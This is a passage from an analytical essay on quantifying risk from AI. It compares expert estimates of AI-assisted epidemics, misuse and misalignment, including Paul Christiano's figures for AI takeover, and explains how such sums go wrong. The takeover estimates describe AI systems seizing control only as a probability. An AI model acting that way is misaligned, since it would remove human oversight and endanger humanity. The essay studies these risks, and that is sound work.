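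He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year if AI gave no further help. If AI let another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the chance rose to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

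His estimates of willingness are a useful check on p. He thinks that, among people able to make a virus, about 1 in 100 million of those without scientific training and about 1 in 3 million biologists with doctorates would try in a given year. Even the lower rate is ten times the middle estimate of p. Using it in the formula would raise the middle result from 0.24 to 0.6 percent a century. But his rate includes some people who would try to make a virus without aiming for a million deaths.

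Like the surveys, the model measures catastrophic rather than existential risk. It assumes such an epidemic would most likely kill about 2.5 million people, with 10 million near the top of the range. A separate scenario in which AI also helps discover new viruses raises the most likely toll to 10 million and the top of the range to 100 million, which is still a small fraction of humanity.

### Broader estimates

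MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland of 272 specialists from 37 countries. The specialists rated 24 risks in late 2025, over three anonymous rounds in which they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and 12 percent if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. For misalignment, the figures were about 17 and 9 percent, so this group was at least as worried about people misusing AI as about misalignment.

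Its definition of catastrophe is broad, however, and includes either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005, and a cyberattack could easily do the same without killing many people. The 21 percent is therefore not an estimate of the risk of a million deaths, let alone of existential risk.

Paul Christiano, the developer of RLHF, did estimate existential risk, and he separated takeover by AI from everything else. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the figures he gave in 2023:

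- a 22 percent chance that AI takes over, of which 15 points are for systems that people build and 7 for smarter systems that AI builds later
- a 9 percent chance that most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, as a result of powerful AI or the rapid change around it
- a 15 percent chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way in that period, for example through a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments

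These add up to a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI. We can also use them to roughly estimate the risk that would remain if alignment succeeded. His estimates imply a 78 percent chance that AI doesn't take over, which includes a 24 percent chance that the future is irreversibly ruined anyway and a 9 percent chance that most people die. So if AI doesn't take over, the chance of irreversible ruin is 24/78, or about 31 percent, and the chance that most people die is 9/78, or about 12 percent.

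Someone who shared those views would have to reject the claim outright. But the 31 percent includes dystopias and wars, which the formula leaves out, and Christiano doesn't say how much of the 12 percent is terrorism. If misuse and accidents made up less than about a hundredth of that 12 percent, their risk would be near zero even on his figures. One reader who gave similar odds of a takeover was more sceptical about the other dangers, arguing that the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. This is the same disagreement as the one over x. Christiano's figures don't settle it, because he says he has thought only in passing about everything except the 15 percent for takeover.

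Most other well-known estimates combine the risk from misaligned AI with the risk from people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people attending a summit on existential security, the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out a selection effect, since people who don't find the danger pressing rarely become leaders in AI safety. Even if the 25 percent estimate were reliable, it would be little help in judging the risk from aligned AI, because someone could give that estimate and believe that nearly all of the danger would disappear once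 alignment succeeded.

### Where such sums go wrong

Multiplying averages gives a reliable estimate only if the inputs vary independently. Righetti assumes that AI that made the laboratory work easier would also lead more people to try, so he doubles the share of graduates who would attempt it. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only those graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share willing to try to 1 in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths passed 100,000. The table above doesn't show this effect because it changes one input at a time.

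Uncertainty about the inputs can be linked too. Suppose biology is equally likely to turn out easy or hard for attackers. If it is easy, u is 1 in 10 and defences stop 20 percent of attempts. If it is hard, u is 1 in 1,000 and defences stop 99 percent. The correct chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe is 4 percent, which comes from multiplying the inputs within each case and then averaging the results. Averaging each input and then multiplying gives only 2 percent.

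It is also easy to count the same risk twice. In the MIT FutureTech survey, an AI that helps make a biological weapon fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Each of the 24 risks had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with efforts to reduce it, so adding them would give at least 120 percent. The researchers warn against combining the estimates because they never asked for an overall probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

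The formula has a similar problem, because a already reflects past defences and 1 − d counts them again. If future defences against accidents were no better than past ones, the middle result would rise from 0.24 percent to about 1 percent. The lower x for accidents suggested above would reduce the result, and nobody knows which correction is larger.

The most misleading error is to treat a catastrophe as extinction. The higher figure from the 2025 epidemic study is a 1.5 percent annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which compounds to 78 percent over a century. If 1 in 500 of those epidemics were existential, a high estimate for epidemics near that size, the existential risk over the century would be 0.3 percent. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Amodei worries that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He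 could be right even if existential risk is low.

Headlines make this error more likely because the thresholds differ so much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, but 50 deaths would be enough to count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* used a threshold of 10 million deaths, and 40 percent of its respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing such an event. It is better to ask about catastrophe and extinction separately, as a forecasting tournament with 169 participants did for pathogens, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The organisers didn't collect written reasons for those answers, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so outsiders can't check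 the reasoning.

The last error is false precision. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of first-round forecasts for the same outbreak ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's reviewers became less certain as their forecasts required more assumptions about the real world. The median reviewer's range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Christiano asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. The 0.24 percent above deserves no more trust than these estimates.

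Such wide uncertainty makes it harder to argue that the risk is near zero than that it isn't, because even an unlikely high value can raise the average a lot. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the century's risk is zero and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 10 percent. Their overall estimate is 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000, which already reaches the limit for calling the risk near zero. To call it that, a person has to be more than 99 percent confident that the high values are wrong, not just find the low ones more plausible.
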